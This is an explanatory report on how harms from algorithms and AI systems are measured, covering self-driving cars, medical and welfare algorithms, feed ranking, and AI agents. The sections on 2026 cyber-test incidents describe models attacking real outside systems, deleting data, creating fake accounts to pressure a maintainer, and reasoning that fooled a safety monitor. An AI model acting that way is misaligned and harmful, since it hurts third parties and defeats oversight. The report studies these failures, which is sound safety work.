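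Even then, the tester would know only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than people, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, or for about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

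That conclusion holds for deaths and small improvements. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for reported injuries. Large improvements are also easier to detect than small ones. These differences don't help much before release, when a company has few cars, but they help a great deal once a service carries passengers every day.

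The first step of the derivation is the weakest because miles do not all carry the same risk. A fleet that drives only on dry, quiet streets can collect a clean record quickly. Companies also change their software, and miles driven by last year's version are evidence about this year's only if the changes did not make the cars more dangerous.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because their figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes in a category for serious injuries instead of separately, because it has driven too few miles to compare them reliably with the human rate.

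| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which account for about half of its remaining injury crashes.

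Waymo's researchers built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They took police reports of crashes and state figures for miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.
2. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A taxi fleet's record is of the second kind, so comparing it with the first would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.
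3. They raised the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these never reach the police.
4. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The benchmark for injury crashes varies widely by location. It is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both cities.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to dispute, because it is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows the same 82% reduction.

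Luck is also a poor explanation for Waymo's lower crash rate. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had about three. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be roughly one in a billion.

A driverless taxi has one fewer person on board who could get hurt, and sometimes it is empty. This probably explains part of Waymo's lower injury rate, but not its lower rate of airbag deployments, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it shows that Waymo is safer than the traffic around it but doesn't show that it is safer than a sober person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re made a closer comparison, using insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving.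 Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Whether Waymo is safer than sober drivers is still unknown, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison. It also found that Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers, though the difference was smaller than in Waymo's own figures. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human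 drivers* (2026), the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

Other companies' cars may be better or worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that researchers can calculate such rates only for operators that publish their mileage.

### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

A car can break an important safety rule many times before anyone gets hurt, and Waymo's crash rates would not include those violations. Regulators found several such violations in 2026.

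In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall was a software update, which Waymo said every affected car had already received by mid-November.

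On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the car sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The software had stopped correctly before the assistant gave it the wrong answer, so a test of the software alone could have missed the problem.

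The update doesn't seem to have fixed the problem. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

It is hard to say whether this is worse than human driving. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. Comparing Waymo with people requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus, which the count of 25 violations doesn't show. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about incident reports in general. They help regulators notice hazards, but they are weaker evidence of a system's safety than studies that relate incidents to the opportunities for them. The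 lack of a comparison doesn't excuse the violations, because a driverless car should always follow a rule about children crossing the road.

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. In 2026 it issued a recall because its software could enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed", according to NHTSA's notice. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were then involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic.

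California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents, near one construction site, caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also suspended freeway trips elsewhere. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over how they handled closed lanes and once because they did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

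Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes is not evidence of how safely its cars drive there. When Waymo expanded to freeways, it moved a system with an excellent record onto a new type of road, which is an ordinary kind of distribution shift.

Waymo first responded by shrinking its cars' operating domain, as it also did when they drove into floodwater. In the floodwater case, NHTSA reports that Waymo limited where the cars could go in bad weather and changed their maps before it had a permanent fix. An operator can restrict a system quickly when it has one job and the dangerous conditions are easy to describe.

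One of the year's investigations did involve minor injuries. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says investigators will examine whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. In Waymo's statistics, this is one of fewer than 200 injury crashes, and the average can't show whether a more careful driver would have slowed down.

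### The sepsis alarm that came too late

The Epic sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise is a useful contrast with Waymo because its developer's published accuracy figures were wrong by a wide margin for at least one large hospital. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the tool against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system in 2018 and 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

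A common measure of such a tool is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

They also counted what would happen if the hospital raised an alarm whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

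| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The tool missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It was even less useful because doctors had already recognised most of the 843 cases it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

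The study covered only one hospital system, and doctors disagree about exactly when an infection becomes sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the tool to their own patients before using it. That may be a fair criticism of the study, but in making it Epic also conceded that a hospital could not predict from the published accuracy how well the tool would work there.

Epic released a revised version in 2022. The health news outlet STAT reported that the new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own data. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), also from Michigan, tested the original tool. It had an AUC of about 0.62 when the researchers counted scores from any time before a patient met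 the criteria for sepsis, but did no better than guessing when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

A mediocre alarm might still help patients if it makes busy people look again. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department (Tarabichi et al., 2022), patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when the Epic tool's warnings were switched on, compared with 3.0 hours when they were off. The warnings also went to a pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of involving a second person. It does show that a hospital should measure what happens to patients as well as how often the software is right.

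### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The sepsis tool failed at the task its developer set. Another widely used program did its task well but still treated Black patients unfairly, because the task was badly chosen.

American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out people with complicated health problems for extra care, such as more nurses' time and easier appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such system using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically considered anyone in the top 3% of risk scores for its extra-care program.

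The audit was possible because the researchers had the score for each patient, the data that went into it and a record of the patient's later health:

1. They grouped together patients with the same score, who should have had similar needs.
2. They compared the health of Black and white patients within each group. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed a similar gap, so it wasn't just a difference in how doctors recorded diagnoses.
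3. They compared the same patients' medical costs and found hardly any difference. The score was accurate, but what it predicted was cost.
4. They looked at how cost was related to health. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients who were equally ill, partly because they had worse access to care.

Cost was a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what people care about. It seemed reasonable because ill people usually cost more to treat. But where one group gets less treatment for the same illness, a program that predicts cost will rate that group as healthier. The software never used race, so removing it from the data would not have helped.

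Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% if the hospital had chosen equally ill patients without regard to race.

They then trained new versions on the same data, changing only what the program had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Among people with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

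Changing only the target removed most of the bias, which is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of it. The evidence that the change helps patients is weaker, because the 84% comes from recalculating scores on old records, and the study did not follow patients to see whether more of those who needed extra care received it. The remaining 16% may partly reflect the fact that records of illness depend on who gets to see a doctor.

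An accuracy test would not have revealed any of this, because the algorithm was good at predicting cost. People wrongly flagged by welfare-fraud algorithms receive a letter, but a patient left out of the care programme was unlikely to notice anything wrong, because they didn't know what score an equally ill neighbour had.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

The harm that critics attribute to social media feeds is harder to measure. A ranking algorithm sets the order in which people see posts, and if it ranks angry political posts higher, it might gradually make people dislike their political opponents. No single post does measurable damage, and people who see more hostile posts may have chosen to follow hostile accounts. A researcher who only compares their opinions with other people's can't tell whether the feed changed those opinions.

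Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) therefore ran an experiment, which they describe in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science*. They recruited 1,256 American users of X, who agreed to install a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension intercepted each person's feed and used a large language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. It then changed the order:

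- In one experiment, it moved such posts down the feed for a randomly chosen group, so that they saw fewer of them. A control group's feed kept its usual order.
- In the other, it moved such posts up for the treated group.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made their ratings about two points warmer than the control group's, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare its size to the long-term rise in hostility between the parties over about three years.

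Because people were assigned at random, the difference is hard to explain by anything other than the feed. But two points is a small change for one person, and it would be missed without an experiment. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Piccardi and colleagues needed fewer because they also asked people for their ratings beforehand.

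The experiment was limited to volunteers who used X on a computer, while many people use it on a phone. It lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether the effect would grow, fade or cancel out. It also measured ratings on a scale, not behaviour such as violence or ending friendships. The comparison with three years of national change helps readers judge the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that a different feed would undo three years of polarisation.

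A longer experiment had different results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports a 2023 trial in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on some issues in a conservative direction but had no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. The two experiments' results are compatible, because switching the whole algorithm on or off changes much more than the number of hostile posts.

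The study's most important finding for measurement is that switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect. People had started following conservative activists while it was on, and they kept following them afterwards. So a company could turn off its algorithm for some users, see no change in their opinions and wrongly conclude that it had never influenced anyone. Slow harms are difficult to measure because they take time and because their effects can persist, which may leave researchers with no unaffected group for comparison.

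Researchers could run both experiments without much help from X, because users can choose a chronological feed and a browser extension can rearrange posts. Few outsiders can change the output of a hospital's or a bank's software in the same way.

### Applying the same methods to a general assistant

These studies worked because each system had a defined task, a countable harm and a comparison group. The comparison groups were human drivers for Waymo, patients without sepsis for Epic's tool, white patients with the same score for the health program and users with an unchanged feed for X. General-purpose assistants, such as chatbots, only partly meet these conditions.

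General systems have no defined task, so an overall error rate means very little. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer in 1% of conversations could be excellent if the mistakes are about film trivia but terrible if they are about drug doses. The mix of questions also changes as people find new uses. Waymo's researchers could adjust for its cars driving more in some districts than in others because they had maps and traffic counts for every district, but nobody has equivalent data on everything people ask a chatbot.

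Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a single use, as with the language model that only sorts police reports. The medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite did this with clinical questions. But a good result for one use is little evidence about the others, and a company that sells a general assistant sells it for all of them.

Some of the harms an AI assistant causes can be counted. If it deletes a customer's files or leaks a password, there is usually a record of when it happened. Much of the rest is hard to observe. Someone who follows bad legal advice may lose a case a year later without mentioning the chatbot to anyone. A chatbot company may never learn of such an injury, whereas a car company must report every injury crash to a regulator. Even when incidents become known, outsiders rarely know how many similar conversations ended well, so they can't calculate a rate.

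A comparison group is the easiest condition to meet, at least for short-term effects. Researchers can randomly give some people access to an assistant and compare their work, mood or knowledge with other people's. But people who don't already use one are harder to find each year, and, as with X's feed, someone who gives it up for a month differs from someone who never had it. The choice of comparison also matters, because a chatbot that answers medical questions may be worse than a doctor but better than the web search many people would otherwise rely on.

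By the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars, even a long clean record can't rule out a dangerous rate of the rarest and worst harms. Suppose an assistant has completed a billion conversations without helping anyone to cause a disaster. By the 3 ÷ m rule, the true rate could still be as high as three per billion. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week, that rate would mean about two disasters a week. A longer clean record would lower the limit, but only if the risk stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The risk may change, because criminals look for new ways to misuse a model and developers replace it every few months. It would also change in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where a system causes harm only after building up a perfect record.

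## Incidents with narrow systems and with general agents

Estimating a rate, such as Waymo's crashes per million miles, requires many similar events. When a system fails in a new way, investigators have only one or a few cases, but they can often work out in detail what went wrong.

### A trading program that did not stop

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a program with one job. The program, SMARS, took customers' orders to buy or sell shares, split them into smaller orders and sent these to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years:

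1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg depended on a counter that told it to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.
4. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
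5. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

Within 45 minutes, Knight's system had made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started to run Power Peg too.

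A specification that ruled this out, such as "never trade more shares than the customer ordered", would have been easy to write. But SMARS had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

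Proving the new code correct would not have helped, because the eighth server was running the old code. A guarantee about a program applies only where that program is installed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

### A risk model inside an unjust process

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance. For several years in the 2010s, the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score each application's risk of being incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and ruled that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials did not learn why an application had scored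 highly.

The authority's response to the mistakes it found did even more damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many with debts they could not pay. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

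The model did roughly what its designers wanted and found applications likely to contain errors. Its use of citizenship was a fault in the model itself, and removing that input would have made the selection fairer. But a more accurate model could have ruined more families, because it would have found more small mistakes for officials to punish. An audit of the scores alone, like the one that exposed the hospital program's bias, would have missed this risk. The model also doesn't account for the whole scandal, since investigators stopped some parents' benefits simply because those parents used a childcare agency under suspicion.

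### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with their company's own model. The model normally proposes molecules that might make safe medicines, but for a conference on the misuse of science, they had it look for toxic ones. Within hours it had generated thousands, including known chemical weapons.

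Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity predictions could be wrong. Producing a chemical weapon also takes skill and materials that a list of molecules does not provide. The researchers were demonstrating a risk to warn others, so their result is weaker evidence of danger than an actual attack would be. It does show that a narrow task can be dangerous even when the model works correctly, since the researchers only had to change the task they gave it.

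### Agents that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Anthropic gave one of the most detailed accounts in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in seven test runs.

In each run, a model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests.

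- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms inspecting new packages.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
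- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice computer shut down on schedule. It concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into an outside system. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for this did not work. It then broke into an outside system.

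Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own reasons.

One experiment undermined the July explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as pointing to a real system in only 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise a real system, but rarely did so when that would have been a reason to stop. Anthropic calls this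 biased reasoning and says the models were also reckless.

Opus 4.7 failed in a different way. When researchers interrupted replays of its run to ask about the target, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When they asked who had given it permission, it always acknowledged that it had none.

The research model behaved much better when it was allowed to stop. Researchers replayed its run with an added instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. It stopped every time, within four steps of finding that its target was down. Testers can easily give agents this option, and they should, but people who use agents at work will sometimes set them impossible tasks without realising it.

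### Telling a model that its target is a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026 during a similar exercise, though this time the testers had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

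The model had referred to the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. To find out whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run in a simulator from just before the model submitted the malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In long tasks, a model relies on a summary of its work so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

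The clarifications did not lower the rate of attacks. Even with all 16, the model continued in all 25 replays. An explicit section telling it not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Researchers have also studied this gap between words and actions in controlled tests.

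Many of the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. Of its answers to that question, 90% cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. 12% called the date suspicious because it was in 2026, the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning. They caution that their evidence comes largely from text the model wrote about itself, which nobody knows how to verify.

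In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, strong hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to mention the possibility (88% of replays instead of 11%) but had no clear effect on what it did. One line stating outright that a computer was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

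The position of the warning may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its warning in the latest result the model had received, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the most recent message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps after it. If this holds more widely, a rule a user states once at the start of a ten-hour job may have little effect by the end.

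Other models behaved similarly, though most did so less often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. The newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its results were fabricated.

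### How the causes differ

Each narrow system produced only its usual kind of output. SMARS sent orders, the benefits model gave scores and the chemistry model listed molecules. The harm, or potential harm, came from the faulty installation of SMARS, the punitive institution that used the benefits model and the change in the chemistry model's purpose. Because people knew what each system could produce, they knew where a safeguard belonged. Knight could have capped its orders, and the Dutch authority could have reclaimed only the money in dispute.

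The agents did things nobody had listed in advance, such as inventing people to win an argument about code. In Anthropic's tests, safety depended on assuming that a model could not reach outsiders. When that assumption failed, the models did not reliably hold back on their own.

Still, the agents' incidents also had ordinary causes, including a misconfigured network and a broken exit command. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, a precaution about as simple as the cap that Knight lacked. The company had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It instead released a version trained without those exercises, partly because staff found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. Uber's managers made a comparable error with a narrow system when they rarely used their safeguard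 against inattentive operators.

Anthropic tested whether a monitor, a second AI model that reads records of an agent's work, would have noticed the attack in the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The narrow cases have no equivalent to this, since Knight's staff overlooked 97 emails without SMARS producing any argument for ignoring them. Other defences would have worked better than the monitor. The filters on Anthropic's public models, which were switched off for the tests, would have blocked all three of the incidents that the company studied in depth.

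### Cases without a denominator

Knight's loss is enough to show that a program with one simple job can do enormous damage. But without a count of the times nothing went wrong, cases like Knight's loss and Waymo's school bus violations can't show whether narrow systems or agents fail more often. Knight's SMARS alone generally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and its uneventful days did not lead to investigations.

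The amount of damage is also a poor basis for comparison. The narrow systems in these cases did far more harm than the agents, but the Dutch model was used on real families for years, while the agents ran in tests that lasted hours or days.

AISI's *Incident Report* does give the total number of runs, and 10 of the 122 included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, which did 43 of the runs. That is a high rate, but it comes from one hacking exercise with safety filters off, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would harm outsiders while doing someone's accounts.

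A very large denominator can be just as misleading. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. Seven runs out of 481 million is about 1 in 70 million, but only 9.2 million of the records showed possible signs of internet access, so most of the others probably gave a model no opportunity to attack an outsider.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look and what they choose to publish. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a set of tests that had internet access, including the test in which the fourth incident occurred. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer. Urbina and colleagues published their experiment as a warning, but someone who wanted to make a weapon would not have published it. An agent is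 also less likely to appear in any report if its reasoning persuades the monitor that nothing is wrong.

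## Experiments on whether safety training carries over to new tasks

When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 about its attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, yet it went on attacking. Other researchers have studied gaps like this in controlled experiments, where they train or test a model in one setting and see whether it behaves as safely in another. These experiments test a modest version of the objection that safe behavior on familiar tasks is weak evidence of safe behavior on unfamiliar ones. Some experiments change the task, and others change only how the model receives a request and responds to it.

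### Why safe behaviour can be harder to learn

An agent may learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) ask whether this happens because training methods are poor or because safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalise. They begin with the problem of steering a machine that disturbances keep pushing off course, which is simple enough for a proof.

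Suppose gusts push a drone sideways. Left alone, it recovers 90% of the lost distance every second. A controller can speed this up by pushing the drone back by a fixed fraction of its distance off course, called the gain. Each task comes with a number from 0 to 1 for how much staying on course matters compared with saving effort. With squared penalties for distance and effort, the best gains are:

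| Importance of staying on course | Best gain for random gusts | Best gain for the worst possible gusts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Random gusts tend to cancel out and the drone mostly recovers by itself, so correcting its course is hardly worth the effort. The worst gusts all blow the same way, so their effects add up. A controller designed for them therefore cancels the whole remaining error as soon as staying on course matters a little, which means the safe gain rises steeply with the importance of staying on course and then levels off.

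The *Lipschitz constant* measures this steepness as the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it. Here it is about 0.1 for the ordinary controller and 1.1 for the safe one. Suppose a learner knows only the best gain for a task with importance 0 and has to guess the gain at 0.05. The ordinary gain must be within 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of the one it knows, but the safe gain could be 0.055 away. To guess the safe gain with the same worst-case error, the learner needs examples 11 times as close together. If each task were described by two numbers like importance, it would need about 121 times as many examples.

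Slutzky and colleagues prove a similar result for machines with many moving parts:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ ÷ (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe)

- K_safe and K_unsafe give the best controller for each task, with and without protection against the worst disturbances, and Lip is the Lipschitz constant.
- ‖A‖ measures how much of a deviation remains after one step if nobody corrects it.
- ‖B‖ measures how strongly the controls act, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when effort is cheap.
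- α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the directions in which deviations last longest, the controls act most strongly and effort is cheapest coincide.

With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, values used in simulations, the multiplier is 0.243 ÷ ‖A‖. If 5% of a deviation remains after each step, the safe controller's constant is at least 4.9 times the ordinary one's. If 30% remains, the multiplier is only 0.8, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is harder to learn. The theorem also requires deviations to die out quickly and the matrices that describe the machine to have a special structure. But in simulations, the safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even when these conditions failed.

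A large Lipschitz constant doesn't always make something hard to learn. A steep straight line has a large one, but two points are enough to draw it. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on earlier research for the link between the constant and the difficulty of generalising, so they tested it directly by training neural networks to predict the best controllers for machines with ten dimensions. After training on 64,000 tasks, the networks had an average squared error on new tasks of about 0.14% for ordinary controllers and 12.7% for safe ones.

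### A simulated drone and an office agent

The team then tried two more realistic settings. In each, they compared two student models, one that learned by copying a teacher that ignored safety and one that learned by copying a teacher that took safety into account.

In the first, the student had to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another could cope with gusts of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight. The student learned from flights to 30 targets and then tried 10 new ones.

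In the second, a small language model with 1 billion parameters created and updated customer records in a simulated web browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, a much larger model from OpenAI. The safe version of the teacher had seven rules, such as warning the user before entering a phone number that doesn't have ten digits. The student learned 24 types of task and then tried 6 new ones.

| Student's task and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
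|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, safety ignored | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records, safety ignored | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records, safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% |

The quadcopter figures are squared errors in parts per 10,000, and the others are the share of actions that differed from the teacher's. The "training tasks" column uses new flights and new customer details for familiar tasks, so the students could not succeed just by memorising training examples. The students copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on those tasks. On unseen tasks, the safe quadcopter students made six to eight times the error of the unsafe student.

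These errors measure imitation, so they don't show how often a quadcopter would have entered a forbidden cube. The office agent's score is an even less direct measure of safety, because it counts an action as wrong unless it matches the teacher's exactly. A sensible warning in different words would fail. The student also never saw the seven rules, though a company could put them in the agent's instructions, as the researchers did for the teacher.

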